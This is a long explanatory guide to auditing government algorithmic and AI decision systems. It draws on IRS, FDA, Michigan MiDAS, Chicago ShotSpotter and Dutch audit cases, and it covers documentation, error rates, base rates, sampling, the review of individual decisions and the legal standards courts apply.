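IRS officials said the documents were incomplete because the new method was still a pilot, because the redesign and the pandemic had caused disruption, and because they wanted to see the results for tax year 2019 first. But the IRS had stopped using the old method after that year and had already decided to use the models for future samples, so by 2024 the system was no longer really a pilot, even though its documentation was still incomplete.

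GAO also found that the IRS had no plan for judging whether the models were a success. The IRS was tracking sensible measures, including the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed, but had set no targets for them. If 45% of the audits in the high-risk sample ended with no change, managers could call that either a success or a failure. Officials said early data showed the new process performing as intended, but GAO warned that, because of statistical variation, the IRS might not know for years whether it is.

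The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Use in IRS Tax Gap Audits Lacks Transparency, Watchdog Says* (2024). The IRS began some fixes while GAO's draft was out for comment, adding the models' variables and computer code to a technical document and drafting a memo on who was responsible for each step. Documentation gaps like these can be easy to fix while the people who built the model are still available.

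TIGTA looked at different models in 2026, so its findings don't show that the IRS ignored GAO. But both times, managers agreed that the documents would be useful and put other work first. In 2024, officials told GAO that an evaluation plan was desirable but the responsible office had competing priorities. This probably won't change until somebody refuses to let a model launch without the documents.

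### FDA's steps for deciding how much evidence is enough

An agency with hundreds of AI uses can't document all of them to the same depth. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a way to set the depth in its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. Companies sometimes use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and FDA has to decide whether to believe it. The draft ties a model's credibility to a particular use.

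Draft guidance does not bind companies or FDA. Anyone using this framework as audit criteria should first check whether FDA has finalized or withdrawn the draft.

The framework has seven steps. The right-hand column applies them to the heating model.

| Step | What FDA asks for | The heating model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question of interest | The specific question the model will help answer | Should an officer hold this payment? |
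| 2. Context of use | The model's exact role, and any other evidence that bears on the question | A flag alone triggers the hold |
| 3. Model risk | A rating based on the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision | High, because nothing else informs the hold and a household may go without heat |
| 4. Plan | How the company will establish that the output is credible, including the data and the tests | Staff investigate 10,000 claims without seeing the flags; at least half of the flagged claims should prove improper |
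| 5. Execution | Carrying out the plan | Staff investigate the claims |
| 6. Results | A report of the results and of any departures from the plan | 48 of 400 flags were right; the report also lists any claims that staff left out, and why |
| 7. Adequacy | A judgement on whether the model is good enough for the context of use | Not good enough for holding payments |

Putting the plan before the results makes it harder to cheat, because the heating agency can't see the 12% result and then set the goal at 10%. FDA also encourages companies to discuss their plans with it early, so that they don't spend months on a test that FDA would find unconvincing.

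Model risk in step 3 depends on model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. In one of FDA's examples, a drug being tested in a trial can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model decides which participants are safe to monitor as outpatients. The risk is high because the model is the only basis for the decision and a mistake could kill someone.

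Influence and consequence can vary separately, even for one model. Here are four ways the heating agency could use its software:

| Use | Influence | Consequence | Evidence a reviewer might expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests an order for reading claims, all of which officers read within two days | Low | Low | The vendor's test report and a check that no claims get stuck at the back |
| Decides by itself who gets a reminder to update an address | High | Low | A small sample of the agency's own records |
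| Prompts an officer to look for proof, and the officer holds the payment only after finding some | Low | High | A test on the agency's own claims, and a sample of held files to confirm that they contain proof |
| Triggers a hold by itself | High | High | A large blind test against a goal set in advance, error rates by group, and a new test after each significant update |

The last column is an illustration. FDA sets no numerical thresholds, and it expects the company to propose tests that suit the risk.

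An agency can easily manipulate the rating by writing that a person makes the final decision, which lowers its burden of proof. As in the dispute over SBA's fraud pilot, a reviewer should rely on a sample of real decisions, not the manual.

A poor result in step 7 doesn't have to end the project. FDA suggests that a company can bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, put controls around the model, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the model's intended use. The heating agency, for example, could keep its model to choose which claims officers read first.

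Under its framework, FDA judges evidence submitted by someone else, an advantage most of government lacks. Under M-25-21, the agency that wants the model also decides whether its own test results are good enough. An inspector general can use the framework's seven steps to structure a review, but will usually arrive after the agency has decided that its own model is adequate, which is the judgment in step 7.

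### What vendors disclose about their own systems

Agencies that buy AI often depend on the vendor for documents. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 state and local public bodies, tried to standardise these documents with an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data and performance. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined what vendors wrote on the form.

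The researchers collected the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods".

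Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't tell which questions the vendor asked or who decided whether the answers were right. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, which would have let buyers compare products.

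The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition posts completed forms in a searchable registry, and several vendors saw them as a chance to attract customers. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Another, asked about performance, reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. That figure is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate. The coalition's review mostly checks that vendors have filled in the form.

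The study has limits as evidence. The researchers scored how much vendors disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true or the products worked, so a vendor with a score of 1 may still sell good software. The sample is small and covers only vendors that dealt with the coalition, which may be more open than others. The researchers also volunteered with the coalition, but they still reached unflattering conclusions about its form.

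The forms are more useful as a source of questions. One vendor wrote that it handles bias through "a mandatory human review process". An agency could ask who the reviewers are, how many cases each one sees in an hour, and how often they change the result. An agency employee described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted that the question was not a trap. Auditors can't offer vendors that assurance, so the agency should ask its questions before it signs the contract and write the important answers into it.

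### The argument over paperwork

Auditors look for a written method because without one, the IRS can't test a model the same way next year, and it won't know whether a change in the result came from the model or from the test. A team that writes down its method also has to decide on details, such as how many missing income values it will tolerate. If several teams keep records in the same form, managers can notice when one of them does no testing.

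People who build models can fairly object that none of this documentation makes a model accurate. An agency can complete every document on the list for a system that is wrong most of the time, as the heating agency nearly did. Documentation also takes staff time, and the IRS research unit has fewer people than it used to. If an analyst has a week to either write up last year's data checks or investigate 100 flagged returns from scratch, taxpayers may well be better off with the investigation.

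Completed forms can also make managers complacent. USDA's inspectors warned that relying mainly on self-reporting "can create a false sense of security", as quoted in FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. They were discussing the department's AI inventory, but an impact assessment can have the same effect if the model's owner writes it and nobody else tests it.

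There is little data on whether better documentation leads to better results. GAO and TIGTA both argued that poor documentation raises the risk of poor results, which is plausible, but neither compared the error rates of well-documented and badly documented models. For now, the main argument for documentation is that it helps when staff leave, models change or somebody challenges a decision.

Most of the disagreement goes away if the file has to include results that could have been unfavorable. An impact assessment that lists "the model will improve efficiency" as a benefit could describe almost any software. A two-page test report that lists the version, the test cases, the goal and every error is much shorter and far more useful to an auditor.

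An auditor who is short of time can pick the most important number in the file, such as the heating vendor's 95%, and ask the agency to reproduce it. If nobody can, the auditor has learned more than they would from reading the rest of the file. If staff can reproduce it, the auditor can then ask who decided which claims were improper, and how.

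## Testing whether the system works

To test whether a model is right about an agency's own cases, someone has to establish the correct answers without using the model, then compare them with the model's answers. Reproducing a vendor's 95% accuracy figure doesn't show this. An auditor can do most of the testing without seeing the model's code.

The auditor starts with a precise claim about the system and a definition of an error, then finds the ground truth (independently established correct answers) for a random sample of cases. Next, the auditor compares the system with whatever the agency used before and reports how uncertain the results are.

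### Stating the claim and defining an error

A test needs a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "at least a quarter of the claims the model flags are fraudulent". "The model improves fraud detection" is too vague for an auditor to test.

An agency may also have conflicting goals for a model. When the IRS piloted a model for selecting individual returns to examine, it expected to collect more tax per hour of examination but also to conduct more examinations that changed nothing, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). Whether the pilot succeeded depends on whether the aim was to collect more tax with the same staff or to leave honest taxpayers alone. At the time of the report, IRS managers had not decided whether to deploy the model.

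The definition of an error can change the result just as much. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties. The agency later reversed most of these fraud findings. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). MiDAS therefore made far fewer errors if an error means accusing someone who had been paid correctly than if it means finding fraud where there was none. The second definition is the right one here because the state was charging fraud penalties. The first would suit a tool that only asked for overpaid money back.

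### Error rates and the base rate

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year, 2% of them fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The model classifies 94,700 claims correctly, so its accuracy is 94.7%. As with the heating model, flagging nobody would score higher, at 98%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 1,600 out of 6,500, or 24.6%, so about three in four people the model flags are honest.

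Readers often confuse the share of honest claims that a model flags (here 5%) with the share of flags that are wrong (here 75%). The second is much higher because honest claims vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, so even 5% of the honest claims is a large number. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of claims that are fraudulent. The table shows results for the same model, with the same 80% and 5%, on different groups of 100,000 claims.

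| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |

Developers often test a model on a set of cases that is half fraudulent and half honest, because fraud is rare and they need enough examples of it. A vendor who did this could truthfully report 94% precision to an agency where the same model will reach only 25%. The reviewer should ask what share of the test cases were fraudulent. Precision can also fall after launch if fraud becomes less common, even if the model doesn't change.

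### Drawing the sample

An auditor can't investigate 100,000 claims but can investigate a random sample of a few hundred. Flagged and unflagged claims need separate samples, because a single random sample of 200 claims would contain only about 13 flagged ones.

Suppose investigators examine a random sample of 200 flagged claims and find that 49 (24.5%) are fraudulent. Another sample would have given a slightly different number, so the auditor should report a range. The usual choice is a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true figure in about 95 of every 100 such samples. Here it runs from about 19% to 31%. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many cases.

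That is enough to show that most flags are wrong. Measuring how many frauds the model misses is much harder. The 400 missed frauds are spread among 93,500 unflagged claims, so a sample of 200 would contain fewer than one on average, and there is a 42% chance that it would contain none. If the investigators found none, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of unflagged claims are fraudulent. That still allows for nearly 1,400 missed frauds, in which case the model would be catching little more than half of all fraud instead of 80%. To find even ten missed frauds on average, they would have to examine about 2,340 unflagged claims.

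An auditor can save some work by sampling more heavily among claims that scored just below the cutoff, then weighting the results to match the whole group. Some of the sample still has to come from the claims with the lowest scores, because those may include a type of fraud the model can't detect. The IRS has started doing something similar. After GAO recommended that it improve the testing of its partnership models, managers told TIGTA they were reviewing a sample of returns the model had identified as having no risks.

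Reviewers who look only at flagged cases can miss serious failures, because a model that flags almost nobody produces few false accusations, and a sample of its flags might look excellent. During the pandemic, Michigan removed fraud controls from MiDAS to process a surge in claims faster, according to a later state audit covered by Bridge Michigan.

### Comparing methods and reporting uncertainty

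A precision of 24.5% may still be an improvement. Suppose officers used to pick claims with a checklist, and 30 out of a random 200 of those picks were fraudulent (15%). The model's precision is 9.5 percentage points higher, although with samples this small the true gain could be from about 2 to 17 points.

The comparison is fair only if both methods choose from the same pool of claims and pick about the same number, because a method that picks only the most obvious cases will look more precise. The auditor should shuffle all the files together so the investigators don't know which method picked a claim, or whether either did.

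The interval reflects only the chance involved in drawing the sample. It doesn't account for investigators' mistakes, or for claims they can't resolve because claimants have moved away or lost their papers. If 12 of the 200 flagged claims remain unresolved, the auditor should report that between 24.5% and 30.5% of the sample was fraudulent, depending on how many of those 12 were fraudulent. The auditor should also name the version of the system tested and the period covered.

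### How ground truth goes wrong

Without a blind investigation, reviewers have to rely on outcomes the agency already recorded, and these often make a system look better than it is, even if the records pass every data-reliability test.

If an agency investigates only the claims its model flags, the agency will know only about the frauds the model caught. The model in the example would appear to catch 100% of fraud when it catches 80%. If the developers then retrain it on those results, it will get better at recognising the kinds of fraud it already finds and learn nothing about the 400 cases it missed.

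The IRS audits many claims for refundable tax credits by mail. If a taxpayer doesn't reply before the refund goes out, the IRS withholds the credit and records the audit as a "change", the same result it records for a proven error, according to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024). Between 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of audits from the main selection system for these credits closed because the taxpayer did not respond.

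Suppose that out of 100 audits, 30 people never reply, 14 prove that their returns were right and 56 turn out to be wrong. The IRS would report a no-change rate (the share of audits that end with no change to the return) of 14%. Among the people who replied, the rate would be 20%. The IRS uses past results to plan future audits, so GAO warned that the agency could be selecting people who are unlikely to reply instead of people whose returns are likely to be wrong. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond than others. IRS officials told GAO that earlier research did not suggest many of those who didn't reply were eligible for the credit. They may be right, but an audit without a reply doesn't show whether the person was eligible. The IRS agreed to calculate the rate without these audits.

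Officials who know that the system has flagged a case may look harder for problems or interpret an ambiguous payslip less generously, which makes them more likely to confirm the flag. The IRS partly avoids this problem with its model for mid-sized corporations because the staff who screen the returns don't see the scores.

### Tax examinations that are still open

TIGTA's May 2025 audit covered four IRS models. One picks the issues to examine on individual returns that an older formula already selected. Another, still in its pilot phase, would select the individual returns themselves. The other two select returns from mid-sized corporations and large partnerships.

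The older formulas are supervised, meaning that developers fit them to past cases with known results. The newer models are unsupervised and learn from current returns with no record of which ones were wrong. The individual issue model, for example, calculates an expected amount for each line of a return and gives higher risk scores to lines that are further from their expected amounts. An examiner gets the top three issues as suggestions and can ignore them.

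This approach lets the IRS use current data instead of old examinations, which avoids training on cases that an earlier system selected. But the software measures how unusual a line on a return is, and an unusual line can be correct. For example, a shop owner whose stock was destroyed in a flood may file a very unusual but honest return. The IRS can learn whether unusual returns tend to be wrong only by examining them, and TIGTA found that it did not always feed the examination results back into its models.

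The IRS's main measure of selection is the no-change rate, the share of closed examinations that find nothing. TIGTA noted in a footnote that, according to IRS managers, examinations that find nothing tend to close sooner than those that find errors, so the rate is too high at first. Suppose the IRS opens 100 examinations, of which 30 will find nothing and 70 will lead to changes. After a year, all 30 that find nothing have closed, but only 35 of the other 70 have. The no-change rate is then 30 out of 65, or 46%, although it will eventually fall to 30%. A new model's examinations are mostly recent, so it will look worse than an old one unless the auditor compares examinations after the same length of time and accounts for those still open.

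TIGTA couldn't make that comparison. Its no-change figures were grouped by type of return and didn't separate the returns a model had chosen. The IRS had no specific data on the results of examinations of returns chosen with the corporate model. The partnership model had helped select 82 returns, and none of those examinations had closed.

The IRS had a baseline for corporations. TIGTA's *The Large Case Examination Selection Method Consistently Results in High No-Change Rates* (2020) reports that nearly half of the returns selected by the older corporate formula and closed in fiscal years 2015 to 2018 ended with no change. But the IRS had no process for checking whether any of its new models did better than the methods they replaced.

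The IRS tested its models to different degrees before launch. It ran a controlled trial of the individual issue model against staff who did the same work by hand. It tested the corporate model on past examination results but did not run a randomised trial, the type of test IRS staff called the highest standard. It tested the partnership model without a pilot. IRS managers also said that different employees had reached different conclusions about the same returns, so the manual method was a poor source of ground truth. They estimated that the issue model would bring in about $26 million a year because 14 employees could move to examination work. This estimate measures staff time saved, so it would be the same even if the model's suggestions were no better than the employees'.

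The IRS agreed to all three of TIGTA's recommendations. It said two of them, using examination results and setting up a measurement plan, would depend on staffing and new Treasury guidance. The third was to combine several algorithms where appropriate, which the IRS said it had already done. TIGTA lists all three as open on the inspectors general's shared website.

The audit's stated purpose was to determine how effective the models were. TIGTA interviewed managers, read the pilot results and analysed published statistics, but did not run any of the models or re-examine any returns. This evidence supports little more than TIGTA's conclusion that the IRS couldn't readily show the models were improving its examinations.

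### Fraud findings that nobody appealed

Michigan's first results came from a state review of some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings in those cases were wrong. By August 2017 the agency had reviewed every unappealed fraud penalty from the period.

| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
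|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | About 70% |

The 93% is higher than the 85% because the first review covered only some of the cases. Neither figure includes claims MiDAS didn't flag, so neither measures how much fraud it missed.

Claimants had appealed only 4,955 other cases, so more than nine in ten penalties were uncontested. The agency later reversed most of those findings, so an auditor who had counted uncontested penalties as confirmed fraud would have greatly overestimated how well the system worked. Some people may not have understood what they were accused of. In April 2016, Michigan's Auditor General found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it had accused them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*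 (2016).

The investigators' cases had a much lower reversal rate, but they may have been different kinds of cases, so the table doesn't show that human review halved the errors. Their reversal rate of 44% is still very high. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on 14,454 of these cases, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked during weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake with annual pay. An investigator who relies on the same averaged wages as the computer will usually reach the same wrong answer, so the investigator's decision is not an independent check. In another 15%, the agency changed its mind after contacting the claimant and getting new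 information.

The review was not blind, because the agency was judging its own decisions while a member of Congress publicly pressed it to look at every case. The agency also reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't. Reversing these penalties was right, since nobody should pay a fraud penalty without proof. But some of those claimants may have committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove, so the reversal rate is a less exact measure of how many people were innocent. Even if a quarter of the reversals were mistakes, about 64% of the computer's findings would still have been wrong.

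### Gunfire alerts with no known answer

The main dispute over Chicago's review of ShotSpotter was about the quality of the ground truth. ShotSpotter, a system sold by the company now called SoundThinking, uses microphones to detect sounds like gunshots. An algorithm flags a sound, a company employee listens to it, and the police go to the location. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) compared 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 with the outcomes officers reported.

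Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 alerts, and 4,556 of those outcomes indicated a gun-related crime. That is 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome and 9.1% of all alerts, which is the figure the inspector general's summary used. The percentages differ because 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. An auditor can calculate how much missing records like these could change the result. If every one of them had involved a gun crime, the share of all alerts would still have been only 26%.

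SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objected that an alert with no physical evidence isn't necessarily false, because the person who fired may have picked up the shell casings or the witnesses may have left. This is a good objection, so 10.9% is probably closer to a minimum for the system's precision than an estimate of it.

The company's own figure has the opposite weakness. The company claimed that only 0.5% of alerts across all its customers were false, citing the firm Edgeworth Analytics, but didn't explain how anyone knew the rest were gunfire. If the figure includes only mistakes that police departments reported, it treats every unexplained alert as a real gunshot, even though officers who found nothing often couldn't have known whether a gun had been fired. The city could get better evidence by firing guns and setting off fireworks at known times and places,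 without telling the company's listeners, and recording which sounds triggered alerts.

The inspector general avoided the argument over accuracy by examining how often police responses produced documented evidence of a gun crime, and found that they "rarely" did. The office acknowledged that poor records might partly explain this. It made no recommendations and wrote that the value of the technology "is not clearly demonstrated by presently available data".

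A comparison with the previous method, mainly residents calling 911, would have been useful. SoundThinking said that its alerts had led the Chicago police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 calls did. This is the company's own analysis, but it is the right kind of evidence because it measures what the system adds. The inspector general cited a St. Louis study that found police responses to reported gunfire rose by about 80% after the sensors were installed, but found no significant reduction in crime from them.

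The alerts also changed how some officers behaved. The inspector general found 1,366 reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match a specific alert, and read a random sample of 72. In ten, officers gave the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it. One of the ten led to an arrest. In another stop, which did follow an alert, officers patted down a man with bulging pockets, found an open can of beer and a pipe, and arrested him for drug possession. A reviewer who treated arrests as evidence that alerts were correct would have counted this one, even though a drug arrest doesn't show that there was gunfire.

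### Auditing controls instead of results

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) assessed nine algorithms at nine organisations against basic requirements the court had developed the year before. Three algorithms met all the requirements. The auditors deliberately chose algorithms with a large impact or a high risk, so this one-third pass rate may not hold for Dutch government algorithms in general.

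The Netherlands Court of Audit found that three of nine government algorithms met basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Those three decide whether drivers are medically fit, match traffic fines to number plates, and check benefit payments. Among the six that failed, the office responsible for identity documents could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. It had outsourced the algorithm's development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

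The Netherlands Court of Audit mostly checks whether each organisation has its algorithm under control. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen explain in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* that the court reads the documents an organisation submits, interviews its staff, and rates each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An algorithm could pass because its owner has good procedures for measuring errors, even if the auditors didn't measure any themselves. Checking controls lets the court cover many more systems, and it has included AI in its annual audits since 2022. But the results don't include an error rate that people affected by these systems could use.

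Switching off an algorithm also has drawbacks. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The Netherlands Court of Audit then did a much broader review, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), for which 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, 167 of them experimental. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and the government didn't know whether many of the systems worked as intended. This is probably not mainly because the software is hard to understand. The court's earlier report, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), concluded that the algorithms it examined were not black boxes and that the auditors could analyse them.

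For auditors who want to go further, the Dutch office and the audit offices of Finland, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom published *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* in November 2020. The white paper draws on the offices' experience with ordinary software audits and some pilot audits of machine learning, and includes a catalogue of audit questions and methods. When it was written, most of the offices didn't yet have much machine learning to audit. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) wrote in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that its auditors weren't finding many examples of machine learning in public decisions at the time.

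### Re-running the model or re-checking its cases

Judging by the methods they described, none of the four reviews re-ran the system.

| Review | What the reviewers used | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| TIGTA on IRS selection models | Interviews, pilot results, published examination outcomes | The IRS could not show that its models were better than older methods |
| Michigan agency on MiDAS | Staff decided 62,784 cases again | Most of the fraud findings were wrong |
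| Chicago inspector general on ShotSpotter | Recorded outcomes and reports of street stops | Police responses rarely produced documented evidence of gun crime |
| Netherlands Court of Audit on nine algorithms | Documents and interviews about controls | Three organisations met the basic requirements and six did not |

Re-running a model can answer some useful questions. An auditor with the right version and the original inputs can check whether the agency's log is accurate. Changing one input at a time shows what affects the score. GAO found that some risk scores in the IRS's system for refundable credits varied by sex and had not been updated since 2001, and a test like this would show how many selections that changes. An auditor can also run an old and a new version on the same claims, which is the easiest way to compare them. (With chat tools, which can give different answers to the same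 question, one run isn't enough.)

But re-running a system doesn't show whether its original decisions were right. If reviewers had run MiDAS again on the same averaged wages, it would presumably have produced the same accusations. Michigan's review found the errors because staff re-examined the cases, called claimants and asked employers for weekly pay figures. An auditor who can do only one kind of test should usually recheck a random sample of cases this way, which is possible even if the vendor refuses to hand over the model.

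## Reviewing a single decision, and how courts do it

Testing a sample of cases can show that most of a model's flags are wrong, but someone who has lost a benefit wants to know whether the decision in their own case was wrong. Appeal officers, ombudsmen and judges answer that question one case at a time, and they first have to find out what happened.

### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose the heating agency refuses an allowance to Walter, a retired man whose only income is a $1,450 monthly pension, although the income limit is $2,000. A reviewer can rebuild the decision from seven items.

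| Item | Where the reviewer looks | What happened to Walter |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A saved copy of the data as it stood that day | The file showed income of $2,900, because a data feed had loaded the pension twice |
| Model version | The score log, checked against the change log | Version 2.4 |
| Output | The score log | 0.91, above the cutoff of 0.8 |
| What the officer saw | The case screen, replayed if possible | "High risk" and the $2,900, but not the pension letter Walter had sent |
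| Time spent | The access log | 90 seconds |
| What the officer changed | The edit history | Nothing |
| Reasons given | The refusal letter and the officer's notes | "Your income exceeds the limit", picked from a drop-down list |

The reviewer needs the data from the day of the decision, because somebody may have fixed the feed since then, and today's file would show $1,450. It is just as important to know what the officer's screen showed. Walter's letter was in the agency's document store, but an officer would have had to open another program to read it.

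Access logs can show that an officer rushed a decision more reliably than they can show that the officer took care. Nobody can check a claimant's income in 90 seconds, but an officer may leave a file open for 40 minutes while doing something else.

The reviewer can then run version 2.4 again with the correct income. If the score falls to 0.35, the duplicated pension caused the flag. But the flag may not have caused the refusal, since the officer might refuse any claimant whose income appears as $2,900. To find out, the reviewer can look at unflagged claims where the same officer saw an income above the limit. If the officer phoned those claimants before refusing them, the "high risk" label is probably why the officer didn't phone Walter.

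If the vendor has overwritten version 2.4, an appeal officer can still read the pension letter and pay Walter. But nobody will know for certain why the model flagged him. That makes it harder to find other people whose pensions the feed loaded twice, and anyone who isn't found will stay unpaid unless they appeal too.

### Real review or a signature

The officer's name on Walter's refusal shows that an officer closed the case. Judging whether officers review flags properly is easier with many cases than with one.

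Reviewers often look at the override rate, the share of a model's recommendations that officials reject. This rate means little unless the reviewer also knows how often the model is wrong. Of the heating model's 400 flags, 352 were wrong, so officers who examined every flag carefully would have overridden about 88% of them. If the officers overrode 12 flags, or 3%, they accepted at least 340 wrong ones.

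Frequent overrides don't prove careful review. Suppose a system flags 100 claims as improper for each of two officers and is right about 12 of them. Each officer overrides 80 flags and clears those claims. The first reads the files and clears 78 proper claims and 2 improper ones, so half of the 20 claims she holds are improper. The second clears claims at random to shorten his queue, so about 12% of the claims he holds will be improper, the same share as among all his flagged claims. A reviewer can tell these officers apart only by rechecking some of the claims they cleared and some they held.

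The agency could also plant errors. It could copy old claims that investigators know to be proper, mark them "high risk" and count how many the officers clear. Airport security agencies do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

The software's design also affects the override rate. If holding a payment takes one click but clearing a flag takes a written explanation and a supervisor's approval, busy officers will hold more payments than they should.

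Reversals on appeal are harder to interpret. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered how often the government's disability benefit decisions were wrong. One side cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among decisions appealed at the last stage, and the other cited a rate of 3.3% among all denials. Both figures could be right because most people didn't appeal. The Court remarked that bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure of a process's fairness.

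The reasons for the reversals are more informative than the reversal rate. If the appeal officer pays Walter after reading a letter that was already in the file, the first officer did not review his case properly. If Walter first sent the letter with his appeal, the first officer may have done nothing wrong.

### Experiments on officials and algorithmic advice

Lawyers and auditors often worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice too readily. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and reported the results in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

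In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whichever source it came from. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, which the researchers attributed to a recent Dutch scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. Because the study compared two sources of advice, it could not show whether participants trusted both too much. It also used hypothetical cases, so participants were not under pressure to clear a backlog.

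*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examines real decisions by staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the displayed scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could also look up a family's history in other records, which the officer who refused Walter did not do.

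Advice can also change what officials try to achieve. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had 2,140 members of the public decide simulated bail and government loan cases. In the loan cases, seeing a risk score made participants more cautious, and they gave out 8.3% less aid. An agency required by statute to help people in need might not want this effect, even if the scores were accurate.

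*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) uses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk assessment only in randomly chosen cases. The assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions, and following its recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than the judge's own decisions. One judge is a small sample, but the same method would work well in a benefits office.

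These results are too mixed to support a general rule that people either rubber-stamp algorithms' outputs or correct them. But they suggest that a reviewer should ask what other information officials had and whether they had time to use it.

### How a court would review Walter's refusal

Federal courts review most agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them to set aside action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". States have similar laws. For simplicity, suppose that Walter's agency is federal and that its appeal office has rejected his appeal.

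The leading case on arbitrary action is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because they expected manufacturers to install belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the regulators, partly because they had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under the ruling, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. A decision is usually arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be put down to a difference of opinion.

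Walter's refusal fails this test because the agency's explanation contradicts the pension letter in its own files. Challenging the model would be harder. If the agency had found that 88% of the model's flags were wrong and still treated each one as good grounds for refusal, its explanation would contradict its evidence. If it had never measured the error rate, Walter could argue that it ignored an important aspect of the problem, but he might lose.

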